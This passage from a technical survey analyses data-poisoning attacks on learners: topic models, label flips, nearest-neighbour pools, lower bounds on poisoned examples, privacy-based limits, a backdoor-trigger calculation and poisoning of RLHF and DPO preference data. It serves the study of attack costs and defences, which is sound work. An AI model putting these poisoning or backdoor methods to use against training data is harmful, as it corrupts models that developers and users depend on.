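LDA ignores word order, so the attacker can insert "marijuana" anywhere in a speech with the same effect on the learner. But a human reader may notice a word that doesn't fit its sentence. Mei and Zhu therefore also tried an attack that works with whole sentences, on a collection of New Year's wishes. This attack moved the word "president" from one topic to another by changing 0.38 percent of the corpus.

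Editing by sentence gives the attacker less control than editing by word. A sentence containing "president" also adds other words, which change the weights in the topics and the mix of topics in the document. The attacker has to find sentences whose other words help, or at least do little harm. This may explain the higher percentage, but the experiment also used another corpus, another word and a different goal, so it doesn't show how much of the increase comes from keeping the edits readable. Measuring that would require a word attack and a sentence attack on the same target.

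A table in the paper lists the sentence attack under the Congress debates, which must be a mistake. The table gives 500 sentences as 0.55 percent of the corpus, which implies a total of about 91,000 sentences and so fits the wishes rather than the debates. For a corpus of that size, the 0.38 percent for "president" would be about 345 sentences.

### A victim who uses Gibbs sampling

Many users train LDA by collapsed Gibbs sampling instead of variational inference. The sampler assigns every token to a topic, then repeatedly goes through the corpus and redraws each assignment at random, given all the others. In *EvaLDA* (2020), Zhou, Chen and colleagues call it the predominant method of its kind and point out that this long simulation makes gradient-based attacks infeasible. The sampler has no fixed-point equations for an attacker to differentiate.

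Mei and Zhu nevertheless found that a corpus poisoned for variational inference also worked on LDA trained by Gibbs sampling. Gibbs sampling redraws a word's topic with probability proportional to the word's probability in that topic times the topic's current weight in the document. Variational inference uses the same two factors to divide a word among topics, which may explain why the attack worked on both. An extra "marijuana" in a document dominated by the target topic will usually end up in that topic under either method.

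The result also eases the worry about local optima a little. A Gibbs sampler doesn't start from the attacker's variational solution, so the attack can't have depended entirely on the victim finding that fixed point. And the attacker doesn't need to know which of the two methods the victim uses, although both fit the same model.

### Work since 2015

Later research on the security of topic models has mostly concerned test-time attacks. Zhou and colleagues raise a chosen topic's rank in a document by replacing words with similar ones. They prove that finding the best replacements is NP-hard and use a greedy algorithm. On papers from the NIPS machine learning conference, replacing 1 percent of a document's words raised the target topic from rank 10 to about rank 7 on average.

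An author might attack a topic model to steer a scientific paper toward friendly reviewers. In *No more Reviewer #2*, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2023) carried out such an attack on reviewer-assignment systems, which they say use statistical topic models to characterize submissions. They altered papers so that the system selected or removed particular reviewers, and report that the altered papers remained plausible.

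Zhou and colleagues argue that poisoning LDA is harder in practice because it requires permission to edit the entire training corpus. This overstates the requirement somewhat. The attack on "marijuana" changed 320 of the 2,740 documents, so the attacker needed to read the whole corpus but edit only part of it. However, the optimization chose those documents from the whole corpus, and if an attacker could edit only some other 320, a much smaller share of each added word might be assigned to the target topic.

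The closest successors to the LDA attack come from Bayesian statistics. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, write that researchers have paid little attention to attacks on Bayesian models, and cite the LDA attack as one of the few exceptions. Their attacker deletes or copies observations to move the victim's posterior toward a target distribution. Like the LDA attack, one family of their attacks relaxes whole numbers to real ones, follows a gradient and rounds at the end. Computing the gradient requires only samples from the posterior.

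Their problem is easier to optimize than the one for LDA. The objective, the KL divergence from the target posterior to the poisoned one, is convex in the number of copies of each observation because its matrix of second derivatives is a covariance matrix. Under some further conditions, gradient descent provably approaches the best relaxed attack, but the proof doesn't cover the rounding. In a simulated regression with 100 observations, the attacks that round at the end moved away from the target distribution when the attacker could make more than 40 changes. Carreau and colleagues think rounding was the likely cause.

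Their most striking example is a trial of microcredit with 16,560 businesses in Mexico. On the clean data, the estimated effect on profits was −4.71, with a 95 percent credible interval that slightly crossed zero. Deleting or copying 20 data points, 0.12 percent of the total, changed the estimate to 6.28, with an interval from 0.02 to 12.43. As with "marijuana", changing a tiny proportion of the data would change a reader's conclusion.

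Carreau and colleagues say that their attacks apply to any Bayesian model from which one can sample, but they didn't try a topic model. Unlike a regression posterior, LDA's exact posterior under the usual symmetric priors doesn't change when the topics are renumbered. Every topic therefore has the same average word probabilities, and "marijuana in topic 3" isn't a meaningful target. In practice a sampler tends to stay near one numbering, but then its samples represent only part of the posterior, and the convergence proof assumes samples from all of it.

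In *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026), the attacker specifies only a few posterior averages, or a decision that depends on them, instead of a whole target posterior. This would suit a topic model better, since an attacker who wants one word in a list has no preference about thousands of others. The attacker could, for instance, target the posterior probability that "marijuana" and "crime" appear in the top ten words of the same topic, which doesn't depend on how the topics are numbered. The paper's experiments use regression and hierarchical models, so this approach too remains untested on text.

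Neural topic models, which train a neural network to find topics, seem not to have been tested for poisoning. *A Survey on Neural Topic Models* (2024) lists challenges in its overview, including evaluation, low-quality topics and sensitivity to hyperparameters, but not poisoning. These models optimize their parameters directly, without model-specific derivations, so the three sets of equations for LDA don't apply. An attacker would instead have to differentiate through the network's training, which isn't convex either. The reason for choosing documents carefully may still apply, because a neural model also has to infer an added word's topic from the rest of the document.

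## When the attacker can only flip labels or add existing items

The gradient method for SVMs and logistic regression needs changes that can be arbitrarily small, so it doesn't help an attacker who can only flip labels or only add messages from an existing collection. The attacker could allow intermediate labels during the search and round them at the end, as in the topic-model attack, but a label that moves 30 percent of the way towards "not spam" rounds back to "spam".

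Trying every combination of label flips isn't practical. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), Xiao, Xiao and Eckert looked for the best 20 labels to flip in a training set of 300. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose them, and the researchers stopped their program after running it for a month on a 12-core workstation.

### Hard problems inside teaching

Zhu describes teaching exact parameters with the fewest examples as NP-hard in general. Zhu and colleagues call some simple teaching problems NP-hard, including the classic set cover and subset sum problems, but they don't give the proofs.

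Set cover came up earlier with version-space learners, where the teacher wants the fewest examples that rule out every rival of the target. Subset sum asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a given total. A teacher of ridge regression who has to choose from a pool faces this problem even with a single feature. Suppose that every item in the pool has x = 1, the target slope is 2 and λ is 5. At the target, an item with label y has residual y − 2, and the residuals of the chosen items must add up to λθ*, which is 10. If the pool contains the labels 5, 6, 9 and 10, the residuals are 3, 4, 7 and 8. Only 3 and 7 add up to 10, so the teacher must choose the labels 5 and 9. This is easy with four items, but no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently for every long list of numbers with many digits.

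### Label flips as a knapsack problem

In their report on submodular attacks, Mei and Zhu make label flips manageable by simplifying the attacker's objective. The attacker has a target model, flipping the label of example i costs cᵢ, and the total cost can't exceed a budget. Mei and Zhu define the attacker's risk as the target model's total loss on the poisoned data, instead of the distance between the target and the model that the learner returns. Each flip then lowers the risk by an amount that doesn't depend on the other flips:

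gainᵢ = ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ, θ*) − ℓ(xᵢ, −yᵢ, θ*)

The attacker wants the set of flips with the largest total gain within the budget. This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a bag's weight limit, and it is also NP-hard.

For logistic regression, the gain is −m, where m is the example's margin under the target model. If an example has label −1 and the target gives it a score of 6, the margin is −6 and the gain is 6. With the SVM's hinge loss, the gain is also positive only where the target's prediction differs from the label. An attacker with an unlimited budget would therefore give every example the label the target predicts, as an honest teacher does.

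Mei and Zhu use a greedy rule that starts with no flips and repeatedly adds the flip with the highest gain per unit of cost. Suppose the budget is 10 and there are four possible flips.

| Flip | Gain | Cost | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |

The rule takes A and B, for a total cost of 7. C no longer fits, so the rule takes D and ends with a gain of 18. The best choice is B and C, with a gain of 19.

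Mei and Zhu state that the rule always achieves at least 1 − 1/√e, or about 39 percent, of the largest possible gain, but this isn't true of the rule as they describe it. Suppose the budget is 10 and there are only two possible flips, one with gain 2 and cost 1 and the other with gain 10 and cost 10. The rule picks the first, which leaves too little budget for the second, so it gets 20 percent of the best gain. *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example in which the fraction can be arbitrarily small. The guarantee also requires comparing the greedy result with the best single item and keeping the better of the two.

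The widely cited proof of the 39 percent figure had a gap even with that step. Tang and colleagues corrected the proof and raised the figure to 40.5 percent. *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (2021) also credits them with the correct proof.

These figures apply to any monotone submodular objective, meaning that adding an item never hurts, and helps less the more items there already are. Label flips are easier because their gains add up. Suppose the attacker takes flips greedily, in order of gain per unit of budget used, until one doesn't fit. The flips already taken plus that one gain at least as much as the best choice within the budget, so either the flips taken or the one left out must provide at least half of the best gain. If each flip uses only a small part of the budget, the greedy rule does much better. In Mei and Zhu's experiment, no flip uses more than 10 of a budget of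 700, so the rule achieves more than 98 percent of the best gain.

Although the problem is NP-hard, dynamic programming can also solve it exactly if the costs are whole numbers. For 699 examples and a budget of 700, this means filling in a table of about 490,000 numbers. The hard instances have costs and budgets with many digits.

### Fitting the target and learning it

The more serious weakness is that the objective doesn't guarantee that the learner arrives at the target. The learner returns the model with the lowest penalized loss, and even if the target fits the poisoned data well, another model may have a lower one. Mei and Zhu concede this in a footnote, where they call their objective "merely an encouragement" toward the target.

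For the earlier ridge learner with λ = 1 and target slope 2, the target's squared loss is 0 on the example (1, 2) and 4 on (1, 4). An attacker who minimized that loss would choose (1, 2), although only (1, 4) teaches the learner the target.

Even without any shrinkage, the best solution to the knapsack problem can flip labels that move the learner away from the target. Suppose ten examples all have x = 1, nine with label 1 and one with label −1. Logistic regression with a negligible penalty and no bias gives label 1 a probability of about 90 percent. The attacker wants 70 percent, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.85, and could get it by flipping two of the positive labels. But each of these flips has a gain of −0.85, because the target model still gives label 1 the higher probability. Only flipping the negative label has a positive gain, so the best solution makes that flip and pushes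 the learned probability towards 100 percent.

The guarantee thus covers how well the target fits the data, not whether the attack succeeds. Mei and Zhu point out that it holds even if the loss isn't convex. This is possible only because the calculation never involves the learned model.

A more accurate objective would be the target's penalized loss minus the lowest penalized loss that any model achieves on the same data. This difference is zero exactly when the target is one of the learner's best models. For the ridge learner, it is 2 on the example (1, 2) and 0 on (1, 4). But the lowest loss depends on all the labels together, so the gain from each flip depends on the other flips, and choosing them is no longer a knapsack problem.

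Xiao and colleagues use essentially this difference in reverse, for an attacker who wants to move the learned model away from the clean one. They look for flips that make the clean model's penalized loss as large as possible relative to that of the model trained on the flipped labels. Because each flip may change the classifier, they consider it ineffective to choose flips greedily based on the current classifier. Their algorithm instead alternates between retraining the SVM and revising the flips, and it takes about 3 seconds for 300 examples.

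They tested the algorithm on ten real data sets, with 200 training examples from each. On many of them, 20 flips raised the error of an SVM with a Gaussian kernel to 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. A simpler strategy, which flips the labels of the examples farthest from the clean boundary, sometimes pushed the error above 50 percent, which is worse for the attacker because the victim could then beat guessing by reversing every prediction. The algorithm accounts for the learner's reaction, but it is not guaranteed to find the best flips.

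Mei and Zhu write in their 2015 report that they know of no earlier work on label flips. However, *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2014) had already formalized an optimal attack on SVM labels and solved it with heuristics. That paper is in the report's reference list, and Mei and Zhu also cite it in their AAAI paper. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* is older still. The oversight affects the experiments, which compare Mei and Zhu's attack only with random flips.

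### Reversing the weight of one feature

Mei and Zhu tested label flips on a data set of 699 breast cancer cases, each with nine numerical features and a label of benign or malignant. The attacker wants to reverse the sign of the weight on one feature, "normal nucleoli", and keep the other weights unchanged. Mei and Zhu drew the cost of each flip at random between 1 and 10 and set what they call a generous budget of 700. At the average cost, this budget allows about 127 flips, or 18 percent of the labels.

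The attack worked on both logistic regression and the SVM. The weight of "normal nucleoli" approached its target much faster than with random flips, even when the random flips were chosen only from those with positive gains. Mei and Zhu measured the learned weight as well as their objective, so this is direct evidence that the attack can succeed. The other weights kept their signs and changed by at most 0.2. By their plots, the attacked weight had to move by only about 1 for logistic regression and 0.8 for the SVM, so a change of 0.2 isn't negligible.

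The attack probably worked because reversing a weight mainly turns the decision boundary, and relabelling examples to match the target model's predictions turns it the same way. A harder test, which Mei and Zhu didn't try, would be a target that differs from the clean model only in its confidence, as in the example with ten identical inputs.

### Adding items to a nearest-neighbour learner

A nearest-neighbour learner gives each input the label of the closest training example. For this learner, Mei and Zhu can use the attacker's goal directly instead of a stand-in. The attacker chooses items from a pool, labels them all positive and adds them to the training data to change as many predictions as possible. A negative prediction becomes positive if at least one added item is closer to the input than every clean example. The predictions changed by a set of items are therefore all those that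 any of its items would change alone.

This makes the attack a coverage problem. Suppose item A would change the predictions for inputs 1 to 4, item B those for 1, 2 and 5, and item C those for 3, 4 and 6. If the attacker can add two items and follows the greedy rule, they add A and then either B or C, which changes five predictions. Adding B and C instead would change all six. Coverage is submodular because an item covers fewer new inputs when other items already cover some of the same ones.

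Mei and Zhu also state the 39 percent guarantee for this setting. In their experiments every item costs the same, so the simple greedy rule has a stronger guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, which Tang and colleagues report for equal costs. Here the guarantee applies to the attack's actual success, as long as the inputs the attacker uses to measure the changes are typical of those the victim will see.

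One experiment used handwritten digits, with 1 as the positive class and 7 as the negative. Mei and Zhu set aside a quarter of about 11,000 training images as the pool and let the attacker add 40 images from it, less than 1 percent of the training data. By their plot, this changed roughly 4 percent of the predictions on about 2,000 validation images, or about two predictions per added image. They say the attack "greatly misled" the learner, which is a strong description of that result, though random additions had much less effect.

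All 40 chosen images were sevens that the attacker had labelled as ones, and they were spread loosely across the sevens. A mislabelled seven in a sparse region has few neighbours whose classification it could change, while one in a very dense region has many correctly labelled sevens around it. Choosing from a pool of real images makes the added images look normal, but anyone who compared them with their labels would notice the attack.

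The same method had a larger effect on hotel reviews, where the victim model separated reviews with ratings of 1 or 2 from those with ratings of 4 or 5. Adding 40 negative reviews with positive labels, about 2 percent of the training data, changed around 14 percent of the predictions.

### Changing categorical features

Features can also be discrete, as in health records that list a patient's diagnoses. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Predictions over Discrete Inputs in Machine Teaching*, attack such data by adding altered copies of existing records until the model gives one chosen input the label that the attacker wants. Their method repeats the following steps:

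1. Find the k training records most similar to the chosen input.
2. Use the model's gradients to shortlist the features that most affect its predictions, and pick changes to them with a scoring function.
3. Add the altered records to the training data and retrain the model.
4. Stop if the chosen input now has the desired label.

The attacker uses the gradients only to find candidate features to change, so the altered records stay discrete. Retraining the real learner in every round also tests the attack on it, which the knapsack method doesn't do.

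When Wu and colleagues used their better scoring function and added the fewest records per round, successful attacks needed additions equal to 1.2 percent of the data for health records, 5.7 percent for malware and 8.2 percent for a third data set, IPS. On malware, adding 400 records per round instead of 100 raised the figure to 16.3 percent. Smaller rounds need fewer records in total because the attacker can respond to the retrained model more often. The method also did better than two attacks for continuous data, whose results they rounded to discrete values.

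Wu and colleagues describe their work as the first on discrete machine teaching, but Mei and Zhu had already studied label flips and pool-based attacks. The percentages Wu and colleagues report are the shares of records that were enough for their method, and a better search might need fewer. They also leave open whether an attack on a given input is certain to succeed.

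## The minimum cost of an attack

Mei and Zhu's attacker changed about 14 percent of a classifier's predictions by adding 40 hotel reviews to its training set, but a better attack might need fewer. A lower bound on the number of examples is harder to establish, because it has to hold for every possible attack. The teaching dimension is such a bound for a learner that starts without data. In most attacks, though, the victim's clean data stay in the training set and the attacker can only add to them. Clean data make some targets easier to reach and others harder, so the attacker may need fewer or more examples than with a learner that starts without data.

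### What the poisoned examples have to cancel

At the model that a convex learner returns, the pulls of all the examples balance the pull of the penalty. Suppose that the training set consists of the clean data and k poisoned examples, and that the learner returns θ*. Write L_clean for the total loss on the clean data. Its gradient, ∇L_clean, is the sum of the clean examples' pulls, each multiplied by the example's features, with the sign reversed. Moving the clean data to the other side of the balance gives

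Σ gⱼxⱼ = ∇L_clean(θ*) + λθ*

where the sum runs over the poisoned examples only. The right-hand side is a fixed vector, v, that depends on the target, the clean data and the learner. The poisoned examples have to supply exactly this vector. Taking the inner product of both sides with θ* leaves a condition on a single number, Q:

Σ gⱼ(xⱼ·θ*) = Q, where Q = θ*·∇L_clean(θ*) + λ‖θ*‖²

In logistic regression, no example can add more than 0.2785 to the left-hand side, as the calculation of the teaching dimension showed. In an SVM, none can add more than 1. The number of poisoned examples is therefore at least Q/0.2785 for logistic regression and at least Q for an SVM, however extreme the inputs are. If Q is 100, the attacker needs at least 360 examples against logistic regression and 100 against an SVM. (The same target and data usually give the two learners different values of Q, so this compares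 only the divisors.)

This derivation combines two published arguments. Liu and Zhu used the inner product with θ* for a learner without clean data. In that case, Q is λ‖θ*‖² and the bound is again the teaching dimension. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) applied the same step to clean data. It used the average loss instead of the total, and its formula for classifiers has no penalty.

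For a learner without a bias term, an attacker who can use any input can also achieve the bound. If Q is positive, the attacker puts all the poisoned examples at one point in the direction of v, with label 1. This gives their combined effect the right direction, and the attacker chooses the point's distance from the origin to give it the right size. Such a distance exists when k is at least Q/0.2785 or, for the SVM, Q. If Q is zero or negative, a single example is enough (or none, if v is zero). With a bias term, the lower bound still holds if λ‖θ*‖² includes only the weights, but the construction may fail because the attacker can't scale the constant feature that carries the bias.

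### Which targets are expensive

A clean example affects Q through its margin under the target. In logistic regression, an example that the target classifies correctly lowers Q by at most 0.2785, so it replaces at most one poisoned example. An example that the target misclassifies with a margin of −5 raises Q by almost 5, which takes about 18 poisoned examples to offset. This increase has no upper limit because it is roughly the size of the negative margin. An attack therefore needs the most poisoned examples when its target misclassifies many clean examples by large margins.

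To see how much the minimum number of poisoned examples can vary, suppose there are 100 clean examples, all with x = 1, 90 with label 1 and 10 with label −1. The learner is logistic regression with no bias and a negligible penalty, so it learns a weight of 2.2 and gives label 1 a probability of 90 percent. The table compares five targets. The fourth column gives the minimum if the attacker may use any input. The last column gives the approximate minimum if every poisoned example must also have x = 1.

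| Target weight | Probability of label 1 at x = 1 | Q | Fewest examples, any input | Examples at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 15.8 | 57 | 111 |
| 0.5 | 62% | −13.9 | 1 | 45 |
| −0.1 | 48% | 4.2 | 16 | 89 |
| −1 | 27% | 63.1 | 227 | 235 |
| −2 | 12% | 156.2 | 561 | 655 |

Reducing the weight to 0.5 takes a single example, at about x = 28 with label −1. The target model gives such an input a high probability of belonging to the other class, so the prediction error is close to its maximum, and the example's effect on the weight grows in proportion to x. Making a model more confident takes many examples. An example that agrees with the target has less effect the farther it is from zero, because the model already fits it well.

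An attacker who wants only to reverse the predictions can use fewer examples by choosing a target closer to zero. The targets −0.1 and −2 give the same predictions, but the first requires 16 examples and the second 561. For a target of −0.005, one example at about x = 110 with label −1 is enough. With any number of features, shortening the target vector without changing its direction brings Q towards zero, so one added example can teach a learner without a bias term any decision boundary, whatever the clean data. The resulting model gives most ordinary inputs a probability close to 50 percent. As with the teaching dimension, the large counts apply to attackers who also care about the model's confidence.

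This one-example attack works only if inputs can be arbitrarily large. Each example pulls with a strength of at most 1, so k examples of length at most B can supply a vector of length at most kB. An attacker limited to inputs of length B therefore also needs at least ‖v‖/B examples. If x can't be larger than 1, reversing the predictions in the example above takes 81 poisoned examples, enough to turn 90 against 10 into 90 against 91. In this case, a victim who rejects inputs far outside the usual range raises the minimum from 1 to 81.

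### The share of poisoned data

Lu and colleagues express the cost as a share, meaning the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. A share of 1 means that there are as many poisoned examples as clean ones. They call a target reachable if some poisoned data make the gradient of the loss zero at that target, and for logistic regression they derive the threshold

τ = θ*·ḡ / 0.2785, or 0 if this is negative

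where ḡ is the average gradient of the loss on the clean data at θ*. This is the bound above without the penalty, divided by the number of clean examples. Below τ, no poisoned data can produce the target. At or above τ, some can, provided that the model is a binary linear one and the attacker can use any input. With restrictions on the inputs, the condition remains necessary but may not be sufficient.

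There is no threshold for least squares, where a suitable label lets even one poisoned example produce any target.

With more than two classes, the constant rises from 0.2785, and meeting the threshold is necessary but not sufficient. With ten classes, the constant is about 1.10, which makes the proven threshold roughly four times lower. The condition is also only necessary for neural networks, where it applies to the last layer. Because a network's loss isn't convex, a zero gradient at the target doesn't guarantee that training will end there.

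To test the threshold, Lu and colleagues used an attack they call Gradient Canceling, which refines an earlier one by Koh and colleagues. The attacker does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the clean data at the target.
2. Choose a number of poisoned examples, starting from copies of clean ones.
3. Adjust their features by gradient descent until their gradients at the target cancel the clean gradient as nearly as possible.

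The target stays fixed, so the attacker doesn't have to retrain the learner after every step, unlike in Mei and Zhu's method. The researchers retrain only at the end, to measure the effect.

On a simple artificial data set with two features, the results matched the theory closely. Logistic regression classified the clean data perfectly, and all the targets had an accuracy of zero. The attack reduced the accuracy to zero only when the share of poisoned data reached the target's threshold τ. A small share can sometimes be enough, because in a model without a bias, a shorter target vector makes the same errors and can have a threshold close to zero.

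On real images, much of the damage occurred well below the threshold. For logistic regression on the MNIST handwritten digits, Lu and colleagues created a target by directly changing the trained model's parameters, which reduced its accuracy from 92 to 21 percent. The threshold for this target was a ratio of 1.15 poisoned images to each clean one, or about 48,000 poisoned images for 42,000 clean ones. At that ratio, the attack lowered accuracy by 69.7 percentage points, almost as much as the target's 70.9. At a ratio of only 0.1, the attack already lowered accuracy by 63.8 points. The threshold is the amount of poisoned data needed to reproduce this target exactly, so a victim can't assume that serious harm requires as much.

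Lu and colleagues calculated the threshold of 1.15 with the constant for two classes, although the digits have ten, because they found that it predicted the results better. The proven threshold for ten classes is about 0.29. The attack could also use pixel values outside the range of the clean images. When they clipped the values to that range, the loss of accuracy at a share of 0.1 fell from 63.8 to 26.8 points.

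For the neural network ResNet-18 on the image collection CIFAR-10, the target's accuracy was 21.7 points below the clean model's. The attack lowered accuracy by 13.7 points with a share of 0.03 and by 20.0 points at the threshold of 1.29. When Lu and colleagues kept the share at 1 and chose MNIST targets with higher thresholds, the gradients didn't reach zero. This is consistent with the theory, but one search method's failure doesn't prove that no poisoned data would work, especially where the researchers used the two-class constant for ten classes.

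### Comparing the target with a rival model

*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) derives a lower bound on the number of poisoned examples from differences in loss instead of gradients. If the learner returns the target model, no other model can have a lower penalized loss on the clean and poisoned data combined. So if another model has a lower penalized loss on the clean data alone, the poisoned examples have to make up the difference. Suppose the penalty is the same for both models, the other model's total loss on the clean data is 50 lower than the target's, and no valid example has a loss more than 2 higher under the other model than under the target. The attacker then needs at least 25 poisoned examples.

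Every rival gives a valid bound, and the highest is the most informative. The gradient bound is the special case in which the rival is the target itself, shortened very slightly. The difference in loss between the two then depends only on an example's margin, and its maximum, up to a common factor, is 0.2785 for logistic regression and 1 for the SVM. The gradient bound is easy to calculate and holds for unlimited inputs. When the inputs are limited, other rivals can give a higher bound because their bounds can reflect those limits.

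Suya and colleagues study a learner that minimizes the average loss plus a penalty, so relative to the total loss, the penalty grows with every added example. If c is the regularization weight in such a learner, λ equals c times the total number of examples. Each example then supplies at most 0.2785 in logistic regression, or 1 in an SVM, but also raises the requirement by c‖θ*‖². If c‖θ*‖² is greater than the most an example can supply, no training set of any size produces the target. For the target (3, 4) and c = 0.1, c‖θ*‖² is 2.5, so neither learner can be taught this target. With a fixed λ of 0.1, three examples were enough to teach it to an SVM and nine to teach it to logistic regression.

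Suya and colleagues also propose an attack. In each round, the attacker trains the learner on the current data, finds the valid example whose loss under the current model most exceeds its loss under the target model, and adds that example to the data. For a convex loss with suitable regularization, they prove that the learned model approaches any target model that some training data can produce. After T rounds, the largest remaining difference in loss is at most on the order of (log T)/T.

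This attack shows how close the lower bounds come to what an attacker can do. The table gives the number of examples the attack added to an SVM's training data and the lower bound on the number needed to produce the same model. The Adult data set contains records of people with high or low incomes, and its target model labels everyone in a chosen low-income group as having a high income. The other targets raise the overall error on digits (MNIST 1–7) or images (Dogfish).

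| Target | Clean examples | Added by the attack | Lower bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, first group | 15,682 | 1,866 | 1,667 | 1.1 |
| MNIST 1–7, about 5% error | 13,007 | 1,737 | 874 | 2.0 |
| MNIST 1–7, about 10% error | 13,007 | 5,458 | 3,850 | 1.4 |
| MNIST 1–7, about 15% error | 13,007 | 6,192 | 4,904 | 1.3 |
| Dogfish, about 10% error | 1,800 | 32 | 15 | 2.1 |
| Dogfish, about 20% error | 1,800 | 89 | 45 | 2.0 |
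| Dogfish, about 30% error | 1,800 | 169 | 83 | 2.0 |

On Adult, the attack is nearly optimal, and the ratios for two other groups are similar. On Dogfish, it uses about twice as many examples as the bound requires. Suya and colleagues suggest that more efficient attacks may exist, but the bound could also be too low. They compared the target only with the models that appeared during the attack, and comparing it with another model might give a higher bound.

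The number of added examples needed to do the same harm varies widely between datasets. Reaching an error of about 10 percent took 32 added examples on Dogfish (less than 2 percent of the clean data) and 5,458 on MNIST 1–7 (42 percent). In their theory, a target with a lower loss on the clean data is easier to reach, as one would expect from the gradient bound, and they used this to improve an existing method of choosing targets.

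They report no lower bounds for logistic regression. Computing the bound requires finding the largest difference in loss over all valid examples, and their search could settle on a value that is too small, which would make the bound too high. The gradient bound avoids this search, so one could calculate it for the same targets, though it might be well below the number of examples the attack used.

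### A bound from privacy

The bounds so far depend on the learner's loss function. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* derives one that holds for any learner with a particular privacy guarantee. Such a learner adds random noise, either to its objective or to the finished model, so that changing one training item multiplies the probability of any set of resulting models by at most e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. (This ε is unrelated to the attacker's tolerance.) The guarantee is meant to keep the model from revealing anyone's data, but it also limits how much an attacker can achieve by changing a few items.

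If the attacker changes k items, the probabilities can change by a factor of at most e^(kε). The attacker's expected loss, the average of a non-negative attacker risk over the learner's noise, can therefore fall by at most the same factor. Reducing it to one tenth requires changing at least (ln 10)/ε items, which rounds up to 24 when ε = 0.1 and to 3 under the weaker guarantee of ε = 1. Under this form of privacy, no finite number of changes can bring a positive expected loss to zero.

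Many private learners satisfy only a weaker guarantee, in which the probability may exceed the limit by a small amount δ. If the attacker's loss has a known maximum, a similar but weaker bound holds. For example, if ε is 0.1, δ is 0.00001 and the expected loss on clean data is half the maximum, the attacker still needs at least 24 changes to reduce the expected loss tenfold. The bound no longer rules out reducing it to zero, but that would take at least 86 changes.

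Attacks have not come close to these limits. In one experiment with 317 training items and ε = 0.1, the attacker could change every item to bring the model close to a chosen target. The bound would have allowed the expected loss to fall by a factor of more than 10¹³, but the loss remained at about 1.2. Part of this gap is probably unavoidable, because the loss was half the squared distance from the target, and the learner's noise keeps the average distance above zero whatever the data. The paper suggests that the gap may also arise because the bound does not account for how the learner works, or because the attack is not strong enough.

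### Count, share and size of change

An attack that uses few poisoned examples can still poison a large share of the training set or change the data by a large amount.

The difference matters most when the victim collects more clean data. Suppose the clean data double in number but keep the same distribution.

- In logistic regression with a negligible penalty, a target that contradicts the clean data needs twice as many poisoned examples, so the required share stays the same.
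- In least squares, one added example is still enough, but it has to be more extreme. In the earlier case of ten clean examples at (1, 1), the label that one added point at x = 1 needs for a slope of 2 rises from 12 to 22. The count stays at one and the share falls, while the size of the change grows.
- For a private learner with a fixed ε, the lower bound remains at 24 changed items for a tenfold reduction, so it becomes a smaller share of the data. This doesn't prove that 24 are enough.

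More clean data doesn't protect a classifier against every attack. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger, such as an unusual word. Suppose the trigger is a feature that is zero in all the clean data, and the target is the clean model with an added weight s on that feature. At this target, the loss gradients from the clean examples already cancel the gradient of the penalty on all the other weights, so only the trigger's weight contributes to Q, which equals λs². With λ = 0.1 and s = 5, Q is 2.5 and the attacker needs 9 examples against logistic regression, no matter how many clean examples the victim has.

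These 9 examples contain only a weak version of the trigger. If the trigger can only be fully present or absent, the attacker needs about 75 examples that contain only the trigger, because the target already classifies them with a margin of 5, so each one influences the learner less. Neither count depends on the amount of clean data if λ is fixed. If the learner minimizes the average loss instead, the penalty grows with the data, and so does the number of poisoned examples needed.

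The contrast with the other targets arises because no example in the clean data contradicts the backdoor. A victim could raise the cost by adding correctly labelled examples that contain the trigger, but would need to know the trigger. Adding data without the trigger would not change the cost. The calculation covers only linear models. In a neural network, adding the trigger could change the features the network learns for ordinary inputs, and the clean data would then affect the cost.

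### Preference data for language models

Developers adjust language models using people's choices between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fit a reward model to these choices and then train the language model to obtain high rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the language model to the choices directly. The attacker can invent comparisons or reverse the recorded preferences.

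Both methods are closely linked to the bounds above because they typically use the logistic loss. In the usual preference model, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, each comparison is an example for logistic regression without a bias, with the difference between the two answers' features as its input. An invented comparison can therefore contribute at most 0.2785 towards a target reward model. The same constant appears in the analysis by Nika and colleagues, who give lower and upper bounds on the number of comparisons an attacker has to add.

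For RLHF without a penalty for leaving the starting policy, the bounds depend on the number of situations and possible responses, the accuracy the attacker requires, and the size and covariance of the existing data. With the penalty, its strength and the gap between the target and starting policies replace the number of situations and responses. For DPO, the bounds depend on the squared lengths of the two policies' parameter vectors and the size of the existing data.

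The case of DPO without existing data shows how the squared lengths arise from the learner's penalty. Nika and colleagues study policies in which the logarithm of a response's probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant for each situation. The learner's penalty is (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ₀ contains the parameters of the starting policy. In terms of θ − θ₀, the learner's problem is again logistic regression with a penalty on the parameters. Teaching exact parameters θ* therefore takes ⌈λ‖θ* − θ₀‖²/0.2785⌉ comparisons, which grows with the square of the distance between θ* and θ₀. Nika and colleagues conclude that, for distant targets, DPO tends to stay closer to the starting policy under attack than RLHF does.

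They assume that the attacker can find a pair of answers with any desired difference in features. This is a strong assumption, and it conflicts with another part of their setup, which limits the length of each feature vector to 1, so the features of two answers can't differ by more than 2. As with the unlimited inputs above, an attacker who has to write real answers may need more comparisons than the upper bounds suggest.

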